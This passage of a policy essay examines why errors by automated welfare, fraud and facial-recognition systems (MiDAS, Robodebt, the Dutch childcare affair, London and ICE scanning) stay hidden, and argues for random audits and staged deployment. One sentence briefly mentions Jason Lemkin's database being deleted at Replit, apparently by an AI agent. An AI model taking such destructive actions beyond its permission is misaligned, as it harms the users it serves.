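The clearest proof that officials chose a group because it couldn't object would be a memo saying so. No such memo has become public in the cases of migrants, prisoners, claimants and civilians, but an official who thought this way would have little reason to write it down. Australia's royal commission on Robodebt, which could demand internal documents, reported in 2023 that officials had gone ahead although government lawyers had warned that the method was probably unlawful. This shows that the officials were willing to take a legal risk with claimants' money, but not that they chose claimants because claimants couldn't object.

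An agency's conduct may reveal more than its memos. If it drops a tool when one group gains a right of appeal, then uses it on another group that has none, its behavior fits the impunity explanation, whatever its officials believe. The body scanner case comes close to this pattern. For AI, the evidence suggests that agencies' mandates and data largely explain which of them adopt scoring, while weak recourse does more to explain how few checks they apply and how long they can go without them. This is a much less serious accusation than deliberate experimentation on powerless people, and it is more plausible.

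Even a well-meaning agency will miss uncontested errors unless somebody looks for them, as the doctors did in Nairobi, so the oversight problem doesn't depend on intent. Intent matters more for deciding who should look. A clinic that wants to know its error rate may pay for a random sample itself, but if an agency is better off not knowing, an outsider will need the power to take one.

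## How failures come to light, and why some do not

When an agency relies on complaints to notice its mistakes, the time this takes depends on four quantities. The agency makes *n* decisions a month, and a share *p* of them are harmful errors. The visibility rate, *q*, is the chance that a harmful error produces a complaint, appeal or report that an overseer sees. Nobody investigates until *k* of these signals have arrived.

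The agency makes *np* harmful errors a month and receives *npq* signals, so the expected wait before anyone investigates is *k*/(*npq*) months. In that time it wrongs *k*/*q* people on average. In the table, an office makes 1,000 decisions a month, 5 per cent of them are harmful errors, and its managers investigate after 20 signals.

| | Visibility rate of 20% | Visibility rate of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
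| Harmful errors a month | 50 | 50 |
| Signals a month | 10 | 0.1 |
| Expected wait | 2 months | 200 months |
| People wronged by then | 100 | 10,000 |

At the lower rate, the managers would wait nearly 17 years. People who face several obstacles to contesting a decision are likely to be closer to that rate than the higher one.

The number of people wronged before an investigation, *k*/*q*, doesn't depend on the error rate. A system that is wrong half the time just reaches that number sooner than one that is wrong once in a hundred decisions.

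Ranking systems by the number of complaints can also put them in the wrong order. Suppose two offices each make 1,000 decisions a month. The first has an error rate of 0.1 per cent, and its clients report 20 per cent of the errors, so it receives a complaint about every five months. The second has an error rate of 5 per cent, but its clients report only 0.2 per cent of the errors, so it receives a complaint about every ten months. The second office would look safer from its complaint record, although it makes fifty times as many errors.

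The model assumes that errors occur independently at a steady rate, that signals arrive at once and that only wronged people complain. In practice, some people complain about correct decisions. If 2 per cent of the 950 people with correct decisions did so, managers would receive 19 unfounded complaints a month. Ten genuine complaints a month would raise the total by about half, which somebody might notice, but one extra complaint every ten months would go unnoticed. Complaints also take time to reach an overseer, and the agency wrongs another *np* people for each month of delay.

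Software errors are often not independent. For example, one faulty rule can affect everybody with irregular pay. This can help detection, because twenty identical complaints are easier to recognise as a pattern than twenty different ones, but only if the same person sees them all.

### Random audits

An overseer can also check randomly chosen cases, whether or not anyone complained about them. If 5 per cent of decisions are harmful errors, the chance that 59 random cases include none is 0.95 to the power of 59, or just under 5 per cent. Checking 59 cases therefore gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one error, whatever the visibility rate. The office that would wait nearly 17 years for its twentieth complaint could probably find an error in the time it takes to review 59 files.

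Finding rarer errors requires larger samples. A rule of thumb for the sample size is to divide three by the error rate, which gives about 300 cases for an error rate of 1 per cent and 3,000 for 0.1 per cent. Finding one error is a reason to look further, but it doesn't measure the error rate. One error in 59 cases is compatible with a true rate from well under 1 per cent to about 9 per cent.

The calculation assumes that auditors recognise every error in the cases they check. If they miss half, they need to check 119 cases for the same 95 per cent chance. Errors are fairly easy to recognise when auditors can check a payslip, and much harder in an asylum case, where nobody may ever learn what happened to the applicant. Auditors who read only the AI summary of an interview will also miss whatever the summary omitted.

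An audit can work even if errors are not independent, as long as the auditors draw each case separately from a complete list. They could easily miss a fault if they took all 59 files from one office or one week. The audit would also miss people who never received a decision, such as an applicant who gave up on Indiana's online form. If a group makes up 5 per cent of all cases, a sample of 59 will contain only about three of its members, so a group with unusual problems needs its own sample.

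### Three benefit scandals

Three benefit scandals provide a rough test of the model. Only the Dutch affair involved machine learning. Michigan's MiDAS and Australia's Robodebt applied rules that people had written, but they are still useful evidence about detection, because whether an error comes to light depends largely on who suffers it, what they can see and who listens to them. Their errors should also have been easier to detect than those of machine learning. A claimant with a payslip could show that Robodebt's calculation was wrong, but could not do the same for a score that a machine-learning system had based on hundreds of facts.

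| | MiDAS | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | October 2013 | 2015, as a pilot | 2013, for the risk model |
| What the software did | Found people guilty of fraud | Calculated debts from averaged income | Chose which applications staff would check |
| Early warnings | Judges, April 2014 | Government lawyers, 2014 | A lawyer for parents, from 2014 |
| Appeals | Judges upheld 8% of fraud findings | Tribunal members rejected averaging in 431 cases and accepted it in 114 | The highest administrative court backed the agency until October 2019 |
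| Who exposed it | Lawyers, reporters and a congressman | Claimants, lawyers and a royal commission | A lawyer, two journalists and two members of parliament |
| End of the practice | August 2015 | November 2019 | 2019–20 |
| Remedy | $20.8 million in refunds and a $20 million settlement | More than A$2.4 billion in all | At least €30,000 for each recognised parent |

### Michigan's fraud findings

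Michigan's unemployment agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion after the 2008 recession, and auditors found that it might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments. Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* describes this as the background to the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). The state cut the agency's staff by about a third around the time it launched the system, according to Metro Times' *Criminalizing the unemployed* (2015).

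MiDAS compared what claimants and their former employers had reported, and sent the claimant a questionnaire if the two accounts differed. Steve Gray, a law professor who ran a legal project for unemployed workers, said in Michigan Public's *Michigan's unemployment system is an automated mess* (2015) that the program treated a failure to reply within ten days as fraud. The federal appeals court's opinion in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (FindLaw) describes the rules as logic trees, under which some multiple-choice answers also led to a finding of fraud. Claimants then had 30 days to object. After that, the state could take the benefits, plus a penalty of up to four times that amount, out of their wages and tax refunds.

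One of the claimants was an IT specialist whom Metro Times calls Sue. She started a job on February 14, 2014, and the state later sought more than $11,000 from her for fraud. Her lawyer, David Blanchard, worked out that the program had spread her January-to-March pay evenly over 13 weeks, so she seemed to have been working while she claimed benefits in January. Blanchard showed a judge the mistake on a spreadsheet, and the judge dismissed the fraud claim.

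The program also lacked information that claimants had already supplied. The Detroit Free Press obtained records showing that the agency had trouble transferring data from its old computer and that MiDAS could not read some scanned faxes, according to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*.

According to figures in Bridge Michigan, the state had reviewed 22,427 of the 53,633 automated fraud findings by the end of 2016 and confirmed only 1,462. The other 93 per cent of those reviewed were wrong. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (State of Michigan, 2017) reports on a larger review, which covered the findings that nobody had appealed. The agency reversed 85 per cent of those the computer had made alone and 44 per cent of those that had also gone to an investigator. Involving investigators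 may have roughly halved the error rate, although the cases sent to them were probably different to begin with.

In most of the reversed cases, the claimant had been overpaid but had not meant to commit fraud. Many therefore owed the state some money. The harmful error was the finding of fraud, which multiplied the debt.

The reviews allow an estimate of the visibility rate. The agency reversed about 44,000 of the 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed. Another 4,955 findings had gone through appeals. The state's Auditor General found that judges upheld 8 per cent of appealed fraud findings and reversed, changed, dismissed or sent back the rest, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). If all the findings that judges did not uphold were wrong, appeals exposed about 4,600 of nearly 49,000 wrong findings, a visibility rate of about 9 per cent.

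At that rate, the model predicts 20 successful appeals for every 210 or so wrong findings. MiDAS was producing that many about every three days, but the appeals took much longer. One early ruling, which blamed a "glitch in the agency's new MiDAS system", came on 29 April 2014, almost seven months after the launch. If the wrong findings were spread evenly over time, the state had already made about 15,000 by then. The agency failed to act on the judges' rulings, and the state made roughly 34,000 more wrong findings, about twice as many as before the ruling, until it switched off the automatic fraud findings in August 2015.

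A random audit would have been far quicker. About 70 per cent of the unappealed findings were wrong, so three files drawn at random would have had a 97 per cent chance of including at least one wrong finding.

Michigan also shows that the visibility rate can fall as errors increase. Claimants accused of fraud lost access to the free advocates who helped other claimants, so lawyers had to take their cases. By August 2015, Gray's project had stopped accepting new clients because so many people wanted help. Once lawyers have all the cases they can handle, further errors may not lead to more appeals.

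Gray said that in his experience more than 90 per cent of the people accused were innocent. His clients were not a random sample, but the state's first review produced almost the same figure. He and a colleague had sent a report to the US Department of Labor, and Blanchard and others had filed a federal lawsuit that April. Congressman Sander Levin then pressed the state to re-examine old cases. Michigan Public reported in May 2016 that the governor's office had replied that state law barred it from reviewing cases more than a year old, but Levin said the Labor Department had told him otherwise.

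The state settled the federal lawsuit in early 2017 and agreed to notify claimants of accusations and give them time to respond (Hector, *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims*). A separate case did not reach a final settlement, of $20 million, until January 2024. The state's supreme court had limited that case to people who first lost money on or after 9 March 2015, which excluded most of those affected. Of the 8,205 people who qualified, only 3,206 claimed a share (MIRS, *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement*, 2024). Some of the other three-fifths had probably moved or never saw the notice, so it would be a mistake to infer from their silence that the state had done them no harm.

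### Robodebt

Robodebt's averaging spread a person's annual income evenly over the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and then lived on benefits for the other six would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including the fortnights on benefits. The government could then demand repayment of benefits that had been paid correctly.

In 2014, before the scheme began, the Department of Human Services compared averaged debts with ones that staff had calculated manually. Just over 95 per cent were different, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). Some of the differences may have been small, but the department knew that the method rarely produced the right amount. Government lawyers also gave their warning in 2014. The proposal to cabinet did not mention averaging and said that the way officials assessed income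 would not change.

By the end of 2016 the scheme was under heavy public criticism, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). The royal commission concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised it then. Instead, ministers defended it and used the media to attack people who complained. The government hired the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers to help fix some of the scheme's clumsier parts, but never took delivery of the firm's critical report.

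Claimants also won appeals. The Canberra Times reported that the commission counted 431 tribunal decisions, going back to 2016, in which the tribunal was not satisfied that debts based on averaging were accurate. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor and tribunal member, gave the first of five decisions explaining why the method was unlawful. Bill Shorten said in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the government neither appealed against these decisions nor changed its policy. Shorten was by then the responsible minister, and he was a political opponent of those who had created the scheme. An appeal could have produced a public judgment that applied to everyone. Without such a judgment, each decision helped only the person who had brought the case, and the tribunal did not normally publish decisions at this level.

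The scheme took more than A$750 million from 381,000 people who did not owe it, according to The New Daily (2023). Counting only the 431 tribunal decisions, there was about one signal for every 900 of these people, a visibility rate of 0.1 per cent. This rate is an underestimate because it leaves out complaints to the department, members of parliament and newspapers. Even at that rate, if officials had stopped the scheme after the twentieth adverse decision, roughly 18,000 people would have paid, plus those who paid while the appeals were under way.

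External watchdogs did little better. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017, but the National Anti-Corruption Commission found in 2026 that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at the Department of Social Services, had intentionally misled that investigation. The Commission also found that another official had acted corruptly in 2015, but it concluded that there was not enough admissible evidence to refer either of them to prosecutors.

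Lawsuits finally forced the government to act. In early 2019 a claimant represented by Victoria Legal Aid sued, and the department cancelled her debt, leaving the court with little to decide. Victoria Legal Aid brought a second case, and in November 2019 the government conceded that the debt in that case was unlawful. It agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement the following year. The royal commission then uncovered evidence that the claimants' lawyers had not seen, and in June 2026 a judge approved another A$475 million for about 125,000 people, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

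The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) addresses several of these failures. It proposes publishing important decisions from the lowest level of the tribunal and placing a duty on department heads to help the Ombudsman. It also asks the government to consider a body with the power to audit automated decisions. That body would have to publish its findings or be able to stop a scheme, because in 2014 the department did its own check, got a terrible result and carried on.

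### The Dutch childcare benefit affair

Dutch parents receive childcare benefits in advance, and the tax authority checks later whether they qualified. From 2013 the authority used a model, trained on earlier applications, to score new ones by how likely they were to contain mistakes. For part of that time, the score depended partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Staff examined the applications with the highest scores but could not see from the model why a score was high.

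A strict rule applied by staff caused most of the harm. A parent who could not prove she had paid a few hundred euros of her share of the cost might have to repay the whole year's benefit, often more than €10,000. The model affected who was scrutinised, but staff also chose targets themselves. In the best-known investigation, which began in 2014, they stopped payments to about 300 families because they suspected the families' childminding agency. It is therefore hard to say how much of the harm would have occurred without machine learning.

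The lawyer Eva González Pérez, whose husband ran that childminding agency, began contesting the decisions in 2014. In March 2017 a lawyer inside the tax authority, Sandra Palmen, advised it to compensate the families, but her superiors did not follow the advice. The national ombudsman reached a similar conclusion that August. From 2018, reporters from the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL kept publishing documents, while members of parliament Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten kept asking questions. A parliamentary inquiry called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month.

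Many parents appealed to independent judges, but for years, until October 2019, the Council of State, the highest administrative court for these cases, agreed with the authority that the law required full repayment. Successful appeals in Michigan and Australia at least put the problem on record, whereas the Dutch parents' failed appeals added to a record suggesting that the authority was right. A visibility rate based on successful appeals would have been close to zero, even though many parents were complaining.

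### What officials took for success

Each of the three agencies heard early objections from lawyers, judges or its own staff, but officials carried on for at least another year. The model's assumption that somebody investigates after 20 signals is much too generous here, since in Australia more than 400 adverse decisions were not enough to prompt an investigation.

Michigan's officials did hear about the program's results, but they seem to have mistaken harm for success. They said MiDAS was saving money and rooting out fraud, and the state entered it for a national award. The fund that received penalties and interest grew from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). Each wrong finding that nobody contested counted as another fraud detected and usually brought in money, so these errors made the figures look better. The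 judges' rulings may not have stood out either, because judges had also upheld only 21 per cent of the agency's other decisions and its managers were used to losing.

The Dutch tax authority had a better excuse, because the country's highest administrative court kept ruling in its favor. But Palmen's advice and the ombudsman's report gave it good reason to reconsider more than two years before the court changed its position.

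In Robodebt, officials knew about the test results and the legal advice, and the royal commission found dishonesty and collusion to keep the lack of a legal basis hidden. "Silence mistaken for success" is therefore a poor description of the case. People who might have stopped the scheme, including cabinet ministers and the Ombudsman, received false assurance. Stronger appeal rights alone would not have prevented this.

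Weak recourse may delay detection both by reducing the number of complaints and by making officials discount the ones they receive. When an agency sets out to catch cheats, its officials can easily assume that people who protest are cheats. The royal commission said that welfare fraud was minuscule, but that nobody would think so from listening to the ministers responsible. By contrast, Replit acted within days when Jason Lemkin complained about his deleted database.

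### Hidden errors among better-off people

In January 2017, a commentator for Michigan Public asked how long the state would have tolerated the same mistake if it had happened to 21,000 rich people. The implied answer, "not long", is probably right for wrongful seizures of money, which victims can hardly overlook. But software errors can also harm people with good lawyers and steady incomes for years.

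From 1999 the British Post Office used accounting software called Horizon, which sometimes showed that money was missing from branches when none was. Courts convicted more than 900 of the people who ran these branches, many of them respected local shopkeepers. They had defence lawyers and criminal trials, which most benefit claimants do not get. But the law presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it was not, and the Post Office did not disclose what it knew about Horizon's faults. Helpline staff also told callers that nobody else was having the problem, so they took years to find one another. The prosecutions went on until 2015, far longer than the period of less than two years in which MiDAS issued automatic fraud findings.

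Errors can be even harder to see in medicine. Hundreds of American hospitals used a model from the software company Epic to warn staff about sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan checked the model against the records of more than 38,000 hospital stays and found that it had missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. Epic disputed the study's method. Well-insured patients can sue a hospital, but a patient has no way of knowing that a program failed to warn the staff. The researchers found the problem because they examined all the records, including those of patients who had no reason to complain.

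Whether a failure comes to light depends on whether people can recognise the error as well as whether they can contest it. An overseer should be nearly as wary when a private hospital has no complaints on record as when a prison has none.

It is still plausible that errors affecting people with weak recourse are less visible on average, but the evidence is thin. The estimates are about 9 per cent for Michigan, roughly 3 per cent for air strikes in Iraq, as implied by Khan and Gopal's investigation, and 0.1 per cent for Robodebt. These figures are based on counts of different kinds of signal, and nobody seems to have produced a comparable figure for bank customers or private patients.

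Lawyers, reporters and politicians exposed all three benefit scandals, and the victims eventually received compensation, which gives some reason for optimism. But we know about these scandals because somebody exposed them, so they can't show how many similar failures remain hidden. The people who exposed them also had some luck. González Pérez learned about the Dutch families through her husband's business, and reporters in Michigan had to use freedom-of-information law to find out what had gone wrong with the data.

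### What incident databases leave out

Safety researchers often look for patterns in public collections of AI failures, which have the same weakness as complaint records. The best known is the AI Incident Database, which relies heavily on news reports. Its material on MiDAS includes a story about the 2022 settlement, published seven years after the state switched off the automatic fraud findings. A database like this is good evidence that a kind of failure can happen and can help a developer avoid repeating one, but it can't show which systems fail most often.

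The number of incidents is a poor measure of harm, since one incident may be a chatbot's false statement about a celebrity or tens of thousands of false accusations of fraud. Incident databases also rarely include the number of decisions a system made, which is needed to calculate an error rate. If reporters write about one in five failures of consumer products and one in 500 failures in prisons, the database will make prison software look a hundred times safer, relative to consumer products, than it is.

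More reports from the same sources would help, but they would not correct this bias. Random audits could measure it. If auditors examined 100 randomly chosen systems and found serious failures in 40, and the database already included 4 of those 40 cases, the database would be capturing about a tenth of such failures. With a large enough sample, auditors could calculate this share separately for systems used on people with weak recourse and on people with strong recourse.

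## Whether the systems and their lessons reach everyone else

A system can spread to new people without anyone learning from its early use. A city can also learn from a system it never adopts, as when it reads about another city's failed fraud model and decides not to buy one. Early use gives false assurance only if the system spreads and its new users rely on a track record that doesn't apply to them.

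### Police contracts and commercial software in China

The best statistical evidence of spread comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) combined reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with 2,997,105 government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019. They identified 7,837 Chinese firms that make facial recognition software and 28,023 contracts between those firms and public security agencies, mostly police.

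The study first tests whether unrest leads local police to buy the software. A prefecture (a large administrative area) with more unrest may also be growing faster and buying more of everything, so the researchers compared each prefecture with itself in other quarters and adjusted for national trends. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, or about 18 events, purchases in the next quarter rose by 0.2 standard deviations, or roughly 0.7 extra contracts, compared with an average of 1.7.

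Something else could have caused both the unrest and the purchases, so the researchers also used the weather to isolate the effect of unrest. When there are protests elsewhere in China, local weather such as thunder affects whether people in a given prefecture protest too. The weather alone did not predict purchases, which suggests that it affected them only through unrest. Unrest attributable to the weather raised purchases by 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

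Facial recognition software also seems to have helped the police keep control. Weather that usually brings protests had about a quarter less effect on unrest where police had one standard deviation more facial recognition, and about half the usual effect where they had also bought more cameras. The first result is statistically shaky because it missed the usual 5 per cent significance threshold in two of the four versions of the analysis. But facial recognition bought by bodies such as hospitals and schools made no clear difference, so the pattern probably doesn't arise because well-run cities had both more technology and less unrest.

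The firms then sold more to other customers. Two years after its first police contract in a place with recent unrest, a firm had produced about ten more programs than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49 per cent. About five of these were for commercial customers such as shops. Firms with police contracts were also 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting than firms with other government contracts in places with similar unrest. The researchers describe this as a tripling, but the estimate is based on only 176 export deals. A police contract brings a firm money and a great deal of data. One contract in Heilongjiang province required a system that covered at least 30 million people.

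*AI-tocracy* is therefore good evidence that surveillance contracts can support a commercial industry, and reasonable evidence that the technology helps an authoritarian government suppress protest. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI.

The study shows very little about weak recourse because it compares restless times and places with calm ones, not people who can object with people who can't. Hardly anyone in China, even a billionaire, can effectively challenge the public security agencies. The commercial boost to firms also remains when the researchers leave out contracts from Xinjiang, where the state has watched Uyghurs especially closely. It therefore doesn't depend on the group that campaigners most often describe as China's test subjects. The study also doesn't follow individual systems or measure their errors. A shop may buy a new program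 from a firm that grew on police contracts without using anything the police have tested.

### Face scanning by local police, and the watchlists

ICE plans to give face scanning to local police as well as its own officers. 404 Media's *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* describes an internal document about an app for police forces in a programme that lets them enforce immigration law on ICE's behalf. The programme had 1,220 member agencies at the time. NPR's *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (2026) reports that about 1,300 agencies now have the power to arrest immigrants during routine police work. The app compares a face with more than 250 million government records, then displays either an instruction not to detain the person or a code the officer can use to get more information from ICE.

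The document gives a launch date of 24 September 2025, but it isn't clear how many forces use the app. An app that appears to be the same one under another name reached Google's app store on 30 October 2025 and disappeared soon afterwards, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *CBP provides facial-recognition mobile app for state/local law enforcement*.

The plan mainly adds users, since the stated targets are still immigrants. But Biometric Update's *ICE plans to give local police facial recognition app for immigration enforcement* points out that it would bring the technique into traffic stops and jail bookings, and the document accepts that police may scan citizens. Better evidence that the technique is spreading to other people came in June 2026, when the Homeland Security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told Congress that the department had used facial recognition on protesters.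 It had recognised people at a protest in New Jersey who had been at earlier protests in Oregon. The department told NPR that its methods are constitutional and respect civil liberties.

Mackler predicts that AI will spread from immigrants to everyone else, basing this on the surveillance powers that followed September 2001. Congress meant some of them to be temporary, but later renewals made them permanent. She gives no figures, and the history is more mixed than her account suggests. The government now checks every airline passenger's name against a terrorist watchlist. In 2017 the main list held about 1.2 million people, of whom fewer than 5,000 were American citizens or permanent residents, so the worst consequences of the check still fell mostly on foreigners. The government began fingerprinting foreign visitors in 2004, but this has not become routine for citizens at the border. A 2002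 programme that made men from 25 mostly Muslim countries register with the immigration authorities never spread to anyone else. The government suspended it in 2011 and abolished it in 2016.

### London's cameras

Live facial recognition in London has gone from trial to routine use in ten years. Cameras compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist and alert nearby officers to likely matches. The Metropolitan Police first tested it in 2016 at the Notting Hill Carnival, a Caribbean festival, and has used it operationally since 2020, according to South East Londoner's *Live facial recognition*. In 2025 the cameras scanned more than 3.5 million faces, which led to 1,010 arrests.

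From October 2025 to March 2026, the Metropolitan Police tried fixed facial recognition cameras on lampposts in Croydon, south London. About 470,000 people walked past and police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). Crime there was 10.5 per cent lower than a year earlier, the force said in UKPOL's *Met Police Says Facial Recognition Pilot Helped Arrest Wanted Offenders*, though that figure alone can't show whether the cameras caused the drop. The force planned to put permanent cameras on Oxford Street in December 2026, according to Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026). The British Transport Police is separately extending its own trial to London Underground stations, according to its *BTP expands Live Facial Recognition (LFR) trial into London Underground stations*.

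Police scanned crowds in Soho and Leicester Square in 2018 and at Oxford Circus in 2020, so West End shoppers were also among the early subjects. The later move from a Caribbean festival and a Croydon high street to Oxford Street is therefore not a clear example of Doctorow's curve, though it resembles one. On that curve, abusive technology is used first on the powerless and then on people with more power.

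The technology did improve, as Doctorow would predict. In 2020, 87.5 per cent of alerts were false, although the police used the cameras only a few times that year. By 2025, 0.56 per cent were false. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports ten false alerts among more than three million faces in a year. Officers spoke to six of those ten people for less than five minutes each and did not stop the other four.

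The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) is a much better public record than ICE has produced. It lists the watchlist size, alerts and errors for each live facial recognition session. On 6 January, for example, cameras in Ilford scanned about 18,000 faces in six hours and produced 12 alerts, all correct. The log cannot show how many wanted people the cameras missed, but those errors don't harm innocent passers-by.

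One worry is that eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that the force called the sample very small and the imbalance statistically insignificant. Whether it is significant depends on what share of the people scanned were Black. If half were, chance would produce eight or more out of ten about 5 per cent of the time, but if a quarter were, it would do so only about 0.04 per cent of the time.

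Londoners can also take the police to court. Officers wrongly stopped Shaun Thompson in 2024 after a facial recognition alert, and he helped bring a case against the force's policy. He lost. The court found the safeguards clear and effective, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*. Foot (2026) reports in *Liberty slams Met on facial recognition* that the campaign group Liberty still wants the force to stop using the technology until Parliament passes a dedicated law.

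### Systems that stopped, and techniques that came from consumers

Many systems never spread beyond the people they are first used on. Rotterdam's fraud model, Britain's visa algorithm and the Hurricane Score, which ICE retired in 2026, all ended without any known use on better-off people. Amsterdam cancelled Smart Check, a welfare fraud model, after a pilot. Such cases are probably more common than they seem, because an abandoned program seldom makes news unless somebody sues over it. Nobody has followed a complete set of systems from their first use, so we can't say what share spread.

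Other techniques were used on consumers first and later on people with little recourse. Shops tried facial age estimation before the Home Office bought it for use at the border. Banks used voice recognition to identify customers before prisons used it to identify callers. Advertisers looked for people who resembled their customers before an army looked for people who resembled known militants.

These cases suggest that AI systems do not spread only from the powerless to the powerful, but they also show that misleading evidence is a wider problem. A clean record among shoppers can falsely reassure a border agency. Most shoppers whose age the software gets wrong can show a driving licence, so the mistake delays them by a minute and may not appear in the shop's records.

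### Why results from one group may mislead about another

Transfer is the degree to which performance measured on one group predicts performance on another. It can be low even when the first test was accurate and nobody has hidden anything.

The base rate, meaning the share of people who have whatever the program looks for, is the easiest cause to calculate. Suppose a program flags 90 per cent of people who are committing fraud (its sensitivity) and 5 per cent of people who are not (its false-positive rate). A city tests it on claimants whom staff already suspect, 20 per cent of whom are committing fraud, and then uses it on all claimants, 1 per cent of whom are committing fraud.

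| | Suspected claimants | All claimants |
|---|---|---|
| People checked | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Committing fraud | 2,000 | 100 |
| Correctly flagged | 1,800 | 90 |
| Wrongly flagged | 400 | 495 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 18% | 85% |

The program works as well as before, but most of its flags are now wrong. In general, with base rate *b*, sensitivity *s* and false-positive rate *f*, the share of wrong flags is *f*(1 − *b*) / [*f*(1 − *b*) + *sb*]. A second city that learns only that 18 per cent of flags were wrong cannot work out its own share. If it knows *s* and *f*, it can calculate that share from its own base rate, provided *s* and *f* stay the same.

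AI systems and the lessons learned from them often don't carry over from the first groups they are used on to everyone else, because the data on those groups differ from the data on other people. Allegheny County's child-protection model draws heavily on records of public services. A family that pays privately for therapy or drug treatment leaves fewer of these records, so a model like this could miss abuse in richer homes even if it worked well in poorer ones.

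The size of the database also affects how often false matches occur. London's police had about 16,800 people on their watchlist in January 2026, and roughly one passer-by in 300,000 had triggered a false alert. ICE's app for local police searches about 15,000 times as many records. If false matches rose in proportion, the app would falsely match about one person in 20. ICE may use different software and stricter settings, so this is not an estimate of its real error rate. But it shows that an American police chief could learn little about the app's accuracy from London's excellent figures.

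The right cut-off for acting on a prediction depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If missing a fraud costs a bank nine times as much as a needless phone call to an honest customer, the bank should flag anyone with more than a 10 per cent chance of being a fraudster. If an immigration agency thinks wrongly detaining someone is as bad as letting someone abscond, it should detain only people with more than a 50 per cent chance of absconding. An agency that copied the bank's cut-off would detain many people who would have turned up.

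The same error can also cause very different harm depending on how operators respond. None of London's ten false alerts in the year to September 2025 led to more than a five-minute conversation, whereas ICE officers may reportedly treat a match as definitive. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six surveillance and targeting systems in countries ranging from the Netherlands to China. They found the same features enabling authoritarian practices in democracies and autocracies, in different combinations, although they had expected these features to vary greatly between types of government. One such feature is users following the rules so loosely that human oversight stops working. They chose systems with enough public information in English, so the six cases can't show how common this pattern is. Still, the comparison suggests that a lesson about how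 staff misuse a program may apply more widely than the program's error rate.

Faults in a system's logic also tend to carry over when it is used on other groups of people. Robodebt, an Australian scheme, estimated people's fortnightly pay by averaging their annual income. It would have miscalculated a freelance barrister's pay just as it did a casual cleaner's.

### Whether early victims warn everyone or go unheard

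Eubanks and Doctorow urge better-off people to watch how organisations treat the poor, because the better-off will be treated the same way next. This warning works only if people can see how the systems fail the poor. The argument about false assurance depends on those failures going unseen, so the two arguments can't both apply to the same failures.

The two claims are compatible because they usually concern different information. Dorothy Allen, the mother on public assistance who warned Eubanks, knew that her caseworker used her benefit card to track her purchases. Her experience alone was enough to show what the technology let its owner do. She could not have known how often a benefits system wrongly cut people off, because somebody would have to check many cases to find out. Middle-class readers of Eubanks's book may therefore be well warned about surveillance and still have false assurance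 about the systems' accuracy.

A warning can also reach people who have no power to act on it. Australians had read a lot about Robodebt in newspapers by the end of 2016, but the ministers who could have stopped it defended it for nearly three more years.

The warning can also come too late. ICE officers began scanning faces with Mobile Fortify in May 2025, and the document on the local police app gives a launch date four months later. The Oregon arrest in which ICE's app returned two wrong names happened after that date. The warning helps the next group only if someone investigates and passes on the findings before the system expands. In the earlier detection model, the office with the higher visibility rate would wait two months for an investigation, and the other would wait 200 months. If both expanded after a year, only the first would have had any warning.

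The American watchlists show how much public awareness of an error depends on who it affects. In 2004, airline staff repeatedly stopped Senator Edward Kennedy because his name resembled one on a list. It took about three weeks and calls to the Department of Homeland Security to fix the problem, which he described at a Senate hearing. The same year, an FBI agent filled in a form wrongly and put Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, on the no-fly list. She needed nine years and a trial to establish what had happened. Far more people learned of the problem from Kennedy's case, but Ibrahim's was more instructive because it showed that one official's slip could put an innocent person on the list and that the government would fight to keep the reason secret.

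For a warning to arrive, someone affected has to recognise that a system was involved and made a mistake. A lawyer, reporter or auditor has to gather enough cases to show whether the mistake is isolated, and learn enough about its cause to judge whether it would recur among other people. The findings must reach someone able and willing to stop the expansion before it happens.

In most US states, local police chiefs can decline to join ICE's programme. To decide sensibly, they would need to know how often Mobile Fortify has returned the wrong name. People who heard an agency official speak at a conference told 404 Media that ICE officers had used it more than 200,000 times, but no error rate seems to be public.

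## What a sound staged deployment requires

A police chief could judge ICE's app much better if ICE had released it in stages and published the results. Staged deployment means releasing a system to a larger or different group at each stage, then deciding whether to continue, change the system or stop. Drug companies, software companies and AI laboratories all do this, but they start with different people and look for different failures.

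### Drugs, software updates and AI models

A new drug usually goes to a few dozen healthy volunteers, then to a few hundred patients, and then to thousands, some of whom get the existing treatment or a placebo. An ethics committee has to approve the plan. During large trials, an independent board reviews the results and can recommend stopping. A regulator then decides whether the company may sell the drug.

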